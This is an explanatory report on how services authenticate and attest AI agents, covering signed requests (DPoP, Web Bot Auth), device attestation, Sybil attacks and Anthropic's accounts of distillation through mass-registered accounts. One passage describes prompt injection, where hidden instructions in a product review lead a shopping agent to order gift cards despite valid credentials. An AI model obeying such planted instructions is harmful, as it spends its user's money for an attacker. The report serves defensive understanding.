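# Authentication and Attestation for AI Agents

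## What a service can learn about an agent

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software. It might search a shop's catalogue, book a flight or change files in a code repository. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator, and the person or organisation it acts for is its user. The service is the party that receives the agent's request, such as a bank, shop or code host, and it has to decide whose agent this is and how far to trust it. Technical standards call the service the relying party.

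Services have two main technical means of learning about an agent. Authentication proves that a request comes from the holder of a credential, such as a password or cryptographic key, that the service or a registry recorded at registration. Attestation is a signed statement about a device, a key or a running program that the recipient can trace to a hardware maker or platform vendor. Both are older than AI agents, and many people who deploy agents skip them. In its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that users commonly give agents their own passwords, which can leave a business unable to tell the agent from the human. A second post in the series, Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

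### Five questions about one shopping agent

Take an agent whose user, Dana, wants a pair of running shoes from a limited release. The shop sells one pair per customer. The agent opens an account with Dana's email address, and the shop records a credential for it. On the morning of the release the agent logs in, puts the shoes in the basket and pays with Dana's card. Along the way the shop might want to know five different things:

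1. Does the sender of this request hold the key that the shop registered at sign-up?
2. Who answers for the agent if the payment fails or something goes wrong?
3. What hardware and software is running at the other end?
4. How many independent parties stand behind the accounts now queuing for shoes?
5. What does whoever controls the agent intend?

A service can get a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to another. A reseller can hold five hundred valid keys. A thief who knows Dana's password can be using a genuine, fully updated phone. So a label such as "verified agent" means little unless the service knows which question was answered.

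### Holding the key

The simplest credential is a bearer token, a secret that works for whoever has a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard way to use one on the web. The agent adds a line to each request with the word "Bearer" and a string of characters, and the service checks the string and serves the request. An API key, the fixed string that many services issue to customers' software, works much the same way.

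A copied token works as well as the original, so security depends on keeping the token secret. Jones and Hardt required encryption in transit and advised issuers to name the intended recipient inside the token, so that a token meant for one server would not work on another. But encryption in transit does not protect a token stored in a file. NIST notes that agents carry keys and tokens across networks and tools, and that people leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. It concludes that such credentials "do not prove identity".

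A digital signature removes the need to send the secret. The agent generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with the shop. At login the shop sends a challenge, a random number *n* that it has never used before (a nonce). The agent returns a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *n*). The shop runs Verify(public key, *n*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* from that *n*.

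Suppose a thief records the whole exchange. The next day the shop sends a different number, *n′*, and the recorded signature fails because it was made for *n*. Nobody can feasibly turn the old signature into a new one without the private key, which never crossed the network. Breaking into the shop would not help the thief either, because the shop stores only public keys.

Sending a fresh challenge before every request would be slow. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a standard that provides most of the same protection without that step. With each request, the client uses a private key to sign a small record containing the request's method (such as fetching a page or submitting an order), its web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. The server refuses the request if the method or address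 does not match or the time is too far off, and it can use the identifier to detect a reused record. A stolen token is useless without the private key, and NIST recommends DPoP as a protection against token theft.

A server may also require the record to include a nonce, a number that the server picks and nobody can predict. Fett and colleagues explain that without one, malicious code that briefly gets into the client can sign a batch of records dated in the future and carry them off for later use. The nonce prevents this because the code can't know it in advance. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for companies that run agents, likewise has the agent sign its web requests.

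A DPoP proof covers a request's method and address but not the contents of the order, which the standard relies on the encrypted connection to protect. Malicious code inside the client can also use the key without copying it. A hardware-held key is generated inside a chip that signs with it but does not release it, an idea the Agent Authenticator applies to coding agents. This prevents copying, but malicious code in the client can still use the key. Fett and colleagues also stress that a DPoP proof "by itself, is not an authentication or access control mechanism". Anyone can generate a key pair, so a valid signature from an unfamiliar key shows only that the sender has that key. The shop has to get any other information about the sender from registration.

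### Who answers for the agent

At sign-up the shop ties the key to, for example, a free email address or a contract with a company. The cryptography is the same either way. If the shop has only the email address, a valid signature on release day shows that the same unknown party has come back. A contract also gives the shop someone to bill or sue.

Dana's agent raises a further difficulty because either Dana or the operator might be responsible for it. If the agent logs in with Dana's password, the shop's records show that Dana bought the shoes, whatever the agent did. NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials and tie them to the user or system that operates it. The tools for this largely exist for businesses running their own agents, but mostly not for shops serving the public, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The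 FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that would link to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as still in its early phases.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a survey of standards and their gaps, cites industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A service that receives a shared key cannot tell which agent used it or on whose behalf.

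Newer token formats carry the user and the agent as separate fields, so the shop can see "this agent, for Dana". This works for one step of delegation. But if Dana's agent hands the payment to a second agent, which calls a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action, according to Otsuka and colleagues. An agent's description of itself can't supply that proof. Google's A2A protocol, for example, lets an agent publish a signed card listing its name and skills, but no outside party vouches for its contents, so a dishonest operator can write anything.

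### What is running at the other end

Attestation addresses the hardware and software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary and distinguishes three main roles. The attester is the device that produces claims about itself, here the phone or server running Dana's agent. The verifier judges those claims. The relying party, here the shop, uses the verifier's judgement to make its own decision.

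The process begins with measurement, in which a protected part of the device computes a fingerprint of each piece of software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. This typically happens in layers as the machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. The protected part can include more than a single chip. For example, a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), which holds keys in many computers, does not collect measurements itself, so other software has to send them to it.

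Next the device signs the measurements, together with a nonce from the verifier, using a private key that the manufacturer set up. The nonce prevents replay, as it does in a login. Without it, a device could pass inspection once, install malicious software and keep presenting the old statement.

The verifier now has a statement signed with a key it has never seen, and must check whether that key is held in a genuine device. It does this by following a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The manufacturer's main key might sign a certificate for a product line's key, which signs one for the individual chip's key, which signs the measurements. The verifier checks each signature until it reaches a trust anchor, which is a public key it already stores and trusts. It then compares the measurements with a list of known good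 values and issues a signed result.

Finally, the shop applies its own policy. It might accept any phone with an unmodified operating system for ordinary orders and ask for more before a large one. The verifier's result can reach the shop in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device gets the result from the verifier and shows it to the shop, and perhaps to other shops later. In the background-check model, the device gives its raw evidence to the shop, which sends it to the verifier and waits for the result.

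All of this depends on keeping private keys secure. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the device, or the factory process that installs its keys, can forge evidence. They also note that physical possession of a device allows a number of attacks, which matters a good deal when the person holding it is the one under suspicion. Evidence must also be tied to the machine it describes. Otherwise an attacker can relay the shop's challenge to another, genuine device and present that device's answer as its own.

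Even a flawless attestation can leave out part of an agent. Dana's phone can attest to its operating system, but the language model that picks the shoes runs in a data centre the phone has no information about. Attestation also doesn't establish that a genuine device is authorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The company can keep a list of its laptops, but a shop open to the public has no such list of its customers' devices, and anybody can buy a genuine phone.

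### How many parties are behind the accounts

To enforce the limit of one pair of shoes per customer, a service has to count customers, and neither a login nor an attestation provides that count. In a Sybil attack, a single party holds many identities in order to pass for many parties. The attack is useful wherever a service hands something out per identity, such as a vote, a free trial, or a pair of shoes. John Douceur proved in 2002 that it is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities.

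A botnet is a set of other people's devices that one attacker controls remotely, usually through malicious software. The devices are real and belong to separate owners, most of whom don't know their devices are being controlled. If the attacker uses them to send requests to a shop, the requests appear to come from many unrelated households.

Hardware can help against Sybil attacks if each additional identity requires another physical device, a property called scarcity. Scarcity is different from protecting a key against copying. A chip that protects its keys perfectly can still hold a thousand of them, one for each of a thousand accounts, so the shop would also have to know that those keys are in the same chip. Giving the shop that knowledge reduces privacy. Birkholz and colleagues mention Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to a large set of genuine devices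 without revealing which one it is. Unless the designers add a way to link repeat visits, the shop can't tell when one device has signed up two hundred times. Scarcity helps much less against a botnet, because the attacker didn't have to buy the devices.

### Why agents make this harder

Long before language models, shops dealt with fake customers by relying, often implicitly, on people being slow and having only one body each. Otsuka and colleagues point out that human authentication ultimately depends on something a person is, has or knows, all tied to a single individual who is hard to duplicate. An agent has no fingerprint or face to check. An operator can copy its software and credentials with almost no effort, and the copies are cryptographically identical. Many agents also keep no memory between tasks, and the same agent may respond differently to the same instruction, so its behaviour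 is a poor way to identify it.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, a Sybil attack by agents needs only enough computing power, whereas human collusion needs willing accomplices. This is a little too strong for a shop, because every account still needs an email address and a means of payment, which take some money or effort to obtain. But opening a thousand accounts and running them all at once now takes little labour.

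*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts machine identities in companies at more than 80 for every human one, and Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144. These ratios include service accounts and automated workflows of every kind, so they show how many non-human credentials companies already have to manage but don't estimate how many agents will visit a shop.

Running many copies of an agent is not in itself a sign of fraud. An honest operator may run ten thousand copies for ten thousand customers, each entitled to a pair of shoes. If those copies share one key, the shop will mistake all the customers for a single requester. A reseller who gives each of ten thousand copies its own key will look like ten thousand requesters. Counting running programs or keys can therefore produce a number that is too high or too low.

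Without a person present, the shop loses another check. It could require Dana to approve the purchase herself, which may be sensible for an expensive order, but NIST cautions against relying on this. People who receive many approval requests from their agents learn to click "allow" without reading, much as victims of repeated login prompts eventually approve the attacker's.

The shop has no credential it can check to verify an agent's intent. Dana's agent might read a product review containing hidden instructions to order twenty gift cards, an attack known as prompt injection. Its key is still valid and its software unmodified, so every signature and attestation passes while the agent follows someone else's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental gap in agent identity and doubt that cryptography can ever close it. Shops cannot verify the intentions of their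 human customers either. They cap order sizes, watch for odd purchases and hold back delivery until the payment clears, and they can do the same when the customer is an agent.

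## Signed web requests from company agents: Web Bot Auth

To set limits for one company's agent, a shop must be able to recognise that agent when it returns. Web Bot Auth makes this possible by letting any website check the signature on an agent's request, even if the site has never dealt with the operator before.

### User-agent strings and IP lists

Browsers and bots normally send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. OpenAI's crawler for ChatGPT's search feature has "OAI-SearchBot" in its string. OpenAI also publishes the IP addresses that the crawler uses, so a site can check both the string and the address.

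The string alone doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone can type it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) looked for spoofed bots in one institution's web traffic. Most well-known bots send nearly all their requests through a single network, so where one network accounted for at least 90% of a bot's requests, the study treated requests from other networks as probable fakes. It found possible spoofing of 18 bots. The rate was low, perhaps because the institution's filters had already removed many fake requests. The method can't distinguish a fake bot from a real one whose company has rented a few servers elsewhere.

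IP addresses are harder to fake, but the operator has to publish every change and each site has to apply it. Many agents also run on rented cloud servers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that the cloud company lists those addresses as its own, the agent's operator lists them again, and little connects the second list to whoever is renting the machines. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Sharing a secret with each website would be practical only for a few partnerships.

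Wenger (2026) observes that existing ways of identifying AI companies' scrapers rely partly on the companies' voluntary disclosure. Signatures let websites check that disclosure, but companies can still choose not to sign their requests.

### From the key directory to a checked signature

Meunier, of the web security company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the current draft of Web Bot Auth for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF formed a working group for it in October 2025, citing protection against impersonation as one reason in its *WG Action* notice. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard from February 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. It adds rules on which parts a bot must sign and where a website can find the bot's key.

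Suppose the operator of Dana's agent owns the domain agent.example. The process has four steps:

1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a key directory. This is a small file at a "well-known" address, a fixed path that web standards reserve on every domain for this purpose.
2. The agent prepares its request to the shop, joins the chosen parts into a text *m*, and computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). It sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the domain where the key is.
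3. The shop fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file really comes from agent.example. It rebuilds *m* from the request it received and runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*).
4. The shop keeps a copy of the directory, so later requests need no fetch until the copy goes out of date.

Before step 3 the domain name is only a claim, and the draft forbids the shop to base any policy on it. The shop must also record which domain published each key. If it stored keys without their domains, a reseller could publish a key on his own domain, visit once so that the shop stores it, and then send a request that names OpenAI's domain but uses his own key. The shop would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the shop would never fetch OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require a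 lookup by domain and key together.

### A request from ChatGPT

In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT's agent to visit a test page on his website and logged what arrived. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, printed the full request. These are the three signature headers, with long values shortened, some fields reordered and the "https" prefix left out:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
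                 created=1754340838; expires=1754344438;
                 keyid="otMqcjr1..."; nonce="_8jbGwfL...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"; alg="ed25519"
Signature-Agent: "chatgpt.com"
Signature:       sig1=:1AxfqHoc...:
```

The agent signs the parts of the request listed in round brackets. The rest of the first header gives details about the signature, and the agent signs these details too. The last one, "alg", names the signature algorithm.

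| Field | Meaning in this request | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | The destination, Willison's site | A site that receives the request cannot reuse the signature at another site |
| @method and @path | Fetching one particular page | Someone who copies the signature cannot use it for another page or to submit a form |
| signature-agent | The domain chatgpt.com | Nobody can put a different domain in the header |
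| created and expires | Two times, one hour apart | A copy of the signature stops working after an hour |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key | The site does not confuse this key with others in the directory |
| nonce | A value meant for one use | A site that records the values it has seen can refuse a second copy |
| tag | The purpose, "web-bot-auth" | A signature made with the same key for another purpose does not pass as a bot's identification |

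OpenAI signed more than the September 2026 draft requires. The draft requires the destination, the key's domain, the creation and expiry times, the key identifier and the tag, but leaves the method, path and nonce optional. A signature that covers only the required fields works for any page and any action on the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The bot-detection company DataDome published a sample request from Amazon's AgentCore browser whose signature covers only the destination and the key's address, so it can be reused in the same way.

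Even OpenAI's version does not sign the body of the request, where an order for shoes would normally go. An agent can include a fingerprint of the body, but the draft does not require one, because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. Encryption keeps outsiders from copying a signature in transit, but the security companies that many websites place in front of their servers do see it. Under the draft, these companies are not to replay it.

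Because the agent picks the nonce, rather than the shop as in a login, the shop must keep a record of the nonces it has seen, shared among all its servers, to detect a repeat. The draft lets each site decide whether to keep this record. A site that wants stronger protection can refuse the request and ask for a new signature over a nonce it chooses.

The same request had a user-agent string for ordinary Chrome on a Mac, while another header gave the operating system as Linux. Willison at first thought ChatGPT was misrepresenting itself, until he noticed the Signature-Agent header. The likely reason, which Meunier and Major describe, is that an agent may present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly, while a separate signature lets the site know whose agent it is.

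### Who signs and who verifies

Large companies use Web Bot Auth, although it is not yet a finished standard. The September draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF asks readers to treat such drafts as work in progress.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers signs its requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which deliver or filter traffic for many websites, verify these signatures automatically. Google's *Changelog* shows that some of its agents were starting to use the scheme in May 2026. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google explains that it signs only some agent requests, under the domain agent.bot.goog, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well.

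Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers tools for both sending and receiving signed requests. It rents out the AgentCore browser to companies for their agents, with signing off by default. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* presents signing as a way to meet fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. On the receiving side, AWS (2025) announced that its web firewall would automatically allow verified agents. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* instead describes letting each customer choose whether to allow, delay, challenge or block verified agents. A site can also do the checking itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek does for ChatGPT's agent.

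Adoption was low at first. The technology blog DevelopersIO searched its logs two days after the AWS announcement for *AWS WAF now supports Web Bot Auth (WBA)* (2025). It found about 1,500 requests with a signature header and none that AWS had marked as verified. AWS had meanwhile recognised 62,346 requests from OpenAI's GPTBot crawler by the older methods. These figures come from one site in November 2025, before Google had started signing, so they are a poor guide to today's traffic, but they show why a shop could not simply reject all unsigned requests.

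### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

A reseller can buy a domain, publish a key and send correctly signed requests by the next day. The shop then knows that the sender controls, say, fastshoes.example, but it has never seen that domain before. If the shop blocks it, the reseller can set up another. The draft protocol is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

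Domains are also a poor way to count parties. They are cheap, and a reseller doesn't need a new one for each key directory, because every subdomain can have its own. The shop could treat all subdomains of one domain as a single party, but it would then group together unrelated customers who share a domain. In DataDome's sample, the AgentCore key is on a subdomain of an Amazon domain, and the subdomain's name is a long code.

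The big consumer agents can lead to the opposite error. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* labels that agent an "intermediary", meaning the operator's customers can direct it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* warns that a site may trust such an operator without trusting every customer who uses it. If Dana and a reseller both send ChatGPT to buy shoes, both requests arrive with a valid signature from chatgpt.com, and the shop can't use the signature to enforce a limit of one pair per customer. It has to rely on its own customer accounts, which a reseller can open in bulk. Web Bot Auth itself doesn't cover the user's identity or any delegation from the user to the agent, though Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user.

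The draft lets an agent sign an extra header stating its intent, and *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public file in which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. As with A2A's signed cards, the operator can lie in either. The shop also can't be sure that a language model is involved, since a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes.

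Operators who want to hide their bots won't sign the bots' requests. An unsigned request might come from Dana at her laptop, a legitimate crawler that hasn't adopted the scheme, or a scraper posing as a person. Meunier and Major insist that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. To tell these visitors apart, the shop needs other evidence, such as their behaviour or an attestation from their device.

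Honest operators may also have reasons not to identify their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that identifying as an agent can be a liability as long as agents cannot prove what they are. A site that turns agents away because it worries about impostors may admit those whose signatures it can check, but a site that wants no AI visitors can use the same signatures to block them more reliably. AWS warns its customers that sites may block signed agents.

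### Building a reputation on a stable key

Defenders of the scheme can reply that a site doesn't need to know everything about an operator if it can recognize that operator on later visits, which is one of the draft's two stated objectives. An operator can replace its keys at any time and keep its record, because a site ties the record to the unchanging address where the keys are published.

To get on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, an operator must identify its bot consistently, by signature or an older method, and behave well, which includes keeping to a reasonable request rate and obeying robots.txt, the file in which a website states what bots may fetch. Cloudflare removes bots that break the rules, and after repeated violations it may withdraw verified status from everything the operator runs.

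The risk of a bad record deters an established company like OpenAI, which can't abandon chatgpt.com to escape it. Someone using throwaway domains can abandon them, so the risk of a bad record protects the shop only if the shop trusts an unknown signer no more than an unsigned visitor. The allowlist then determines who gets in, and the signature prevents others from impersonating a signer on the list.

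That protection fails if someone steals the private key. The draft has no way to revoke a key. The operator can remove it from the directory, but each website keeps accepting it until its stored copy of the directory expires, which takes a day with the settings in the draft's example. Blocking intermediaries by reputation is also imprecise. A shop that blocks ChatGPT's agent because of one reseller also blocks Dana.

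Several engineers objected to the working group's whole direction at its meeting in Montréal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care who a bot is or use its identity as a proxy for its behaviour, and thought it a poor proxy. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that wants to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can block it or show it something else. Gillmor also suspected that sites and scrapers would keep trying to outwit each other either way, and that the scheme would only give well-resourced companies a fast lane. John Levine compared the problem to spam and noted that email reputation is still imperfect after three decades.

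Gillmor's example is hard to answer because the scheme's main benefit, better treatment for known bots, would also pressure everyone else to identify themselves. The September draft only partly addresses this. It says that a missing signature gives a site no grounds to treat a visitor differently, but it also leaves that decision to the site. The group has at least discussed an alternative. The IETF (2026) agenda for its July meeting gave a proposal for anonymous bot authentication, presented by Eric Rescorla, as much time as the signature draft.

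### Tying a key to a legal company

If a payment fails, the shop needs a company it can bill or sue, and a domain name may not identify one. A legal entity identifier (LEI) could. It is a 20-character code for a registered company or other organisation, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the worldwide system. The code is public, so anyone can copy it. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds cryptographic proof that the holder is authorised to use the code.

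The proof is a chain of signatures, much like the certificates behind a device attestation. GLEIF signs a credential for each issuer it approves. The issuer checks a company's LEI record and the people entitled to act for the company, then signs a credential that links the LEI to a key the company controls. The company can use that key to sign its own credentials.

To connect this to Web Bot Auth, the operator of Dana's agent could sign a short statement with its vLEI key: "the key with this fingerprint, published at agent.example, signs for our agents until 30 June". The shop would follow the signatures from GLEIF to the issuer, from the issuer to the company, and from the company to the key that signed the request. The September draft defines no format for such a statement, so the operator and the shop would have to agree on one. GLEIF is promoting the vLEI for agents. McConvey (2026),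 in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reported on a paper in which GLEIF calls verifiable organisational identity critical to payments by agents.

A named company is a big improvement on fastshoes.example, but a reseller can set up ten companies and obtain ten LEIs. This costs more than ten domains and leaves a paper trail, which may deter someone who wants a few pairs of shoes but probably not a well-funded fraudster. The chain also stops at the operator. Dana is a private shopper without an LEI, so a shop that wants to know about her needs another credential.

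### What identification reveals about users

Participants at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026, raised the question of whether services should learn more about people like Dana. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions across several groups. In a joint session, the working groups on OAuth and on identities for running programs discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. Another session covered *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a proposal to make agents accountable when they act for users across many services.

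Flanagan finds liability the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends or buys something its user had ruled out, someone has to work out who gave it what authority and who pays. But the records that settle such a dispute can reveal a lot about the user. Visiting several airline websites leaves traces of having looked at flights, while instructions to an agent might also reveal a medical condition, a spending limit and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. Flanagan worries most that services will be able to link one person's activities in different places, even though no single service needs to know about all of them.

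Web Bot Auth in its basic form exposes little of this. A shop that gets a request from ChatGPT's agent sees chatgpt.com, which Dana shares with every other user of the agent. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could then use it to track that person. Someone who runs a personal agent from a personal domain can be tracked in the same way, since every site the agent visits sees that domain. Cloudflare is trying out passing on details about the end user, which could make people who use a shared agent easier to identify too.

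Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it. That would be enough for many purchases, but for the limited-release shoes, the shop must also notice if Dana comes back for a second pair. OpenAI could give each shop a different, permanent code for Dana, so that each shop could recognise her but two shops comparing records could not match her codes. The shop would rely on OpenAI to make sure that each code it receives belongs to a different person.

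## Mass-registered accounts: the campaigns against Claude

Companies that provide AI models also struggle to tell their customers apart. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through subscriptions and an API, which lets customers' own software use the models. It does not sell access in China, but in 2026 it accused several Chinese AI companies of using Claude through tens of thousands of accounts that it calls fraudulent. Anthropic, the service in this case, had working authentication, since the requests came with valid credentials for registered accounts. But it could infer very little from the number of accounts about how many parties were using them.

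### Sixteen million exchanges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. By Anthropic's count, they had over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 accounts.

The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can distil those models too, by sending them a large set of tasks, saving the replies and training its own model to produce similar ones. This takes far more exchanges than one customer would normally have, so a single account sending them all would stand out.

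MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which produces grades that can be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

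According to Anthropic, the labs accessed Claude through proxy services, which hold many Claude accounts and resell access to them. The service forwards each customer's prompt through one of its accounts and passes the reply back, so Anthropic sees the account but not the customer. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

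A single account can serve many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account opened with a randomly generated email address. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

In parts of Beijing, businesses resell Claude from ordinary offices. An occupant of one building in the Haidian district told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Chinese customers (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

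### The evidence against the labs

Anthropic made the attributions with high confidence, citing matching IP addresses, technical details of the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same actors. It used details of the requests to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek and to find matches with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't release the underlying records, so outsiders can't reproduce its analysis. Anthropic also competes with these labs, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

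Others have since backed the general accusation. Toner (2026), a researcher on US-China competition in AI and a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory names all three companies from Anthropic's February post. The advisory carries weight, but it may not be fully independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

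The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called similar White House claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The commerce ministry responded that the US government's charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, makes a more specific objection, accusing Anthropic of using "distillation attack" for three separate things: breaking a contract, opening fake accounts, and forwarding users' data without telling them. The distinction is useful here because fake accounts keep Anthropic from knowing whom to bill, sue or ban, whatever their holders do with the answers. A lab that trained on Claude's answers through one account in its own name might break its contract, but Anthropic would know who was responsible.

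### What a limit per account can do

In June Anthropic accused a much larger company, the e-commerce and technology group Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a letter in which Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, added that the letter went to US senators and named Alibaba's Qwen lab. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

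The most obvious defence is a limit on how much each account may use. Dividing exchanges by accounts shows why it achieves so little:

- February's three labs: 16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account
- Alibaba, to 5 June: 28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account

Alibaba's campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day if every account was active throughout. If accounts were banned and replaced, and a typical one lasted only a week, it would have averaged about 165 a day. A coding agent may send the model a new request after every command it runs, so an honest developer could easily reach either figure.

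The September report has enough detail for a similar estimate of other campaigns. It also covers the lab Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, and the phone maker Xiaomi. The numbers are rounded.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest level | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 771,000 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
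| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

If Anthropic had allowed only 100 exchanges per account per day, Xiaomi and Moonshot would not have been affected, but Alibaba's peak would have fallen from 3 million exchanges a day to 350,000 until it found more accounts. With a limit of *L* exchanges per account per day, an operator who wants *V* exchanges a day needs *V* ÷ *L* accounts, so Alibaba would have needed 30,000 to maintain its peak. Halving the limit doubles the number of accounts an operator needs, but it also halves the number of exchanges every honest customer can make.

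Services often limit the amount of text or computing time instead of the number of exchanges. This catches accounts with long, demanding tasks sooner, but the operator can still spread the work over more accounts. A per-account limit is therefore less effective the cheaper it is to get another account.

The number of exchanges per account also differed widely between operators. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February case came through "hundreds" of accounts. Even if it had used a thousand, they would have averaged 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average for all three labs together. A per-account limit would have restricted Moonshot more than an operator with thousands of lightly used accounts.

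### When a ban is worth the trouble

A ban costs the operator whatever it takes to replace the account. Say a replacement costs *c*, an account earns *v* per day, and the service takes *d* days on average to find and ban it. The operator makes a profit as long as *v* × *d* is greater than *c*.

If an account costs $20 and earns $5 a day, to use made-up numbers, it pays for itself after four days. If the service bans it on the tenth day, the operator has made $30 and will buy another. If the service bans it on the third day, the operator has lost $5 and has a reason to stop. The service can therefore deter operators by banning sooner or by making accounts more expensive. Banning sooner means deciding on less evidence, which will cut off more honest customers.

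Replacement accounts have been cheap. In September Anthropic reported that proxy services open accounts using false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. With a stolen card, someone else pays for the subscription, and *c* falls to the price of the card details plus a few minutes' work.

In Anthropic's own cases, operators recovered quickly from bans. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. In May, Anthropic banned every account it could connect to a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further.

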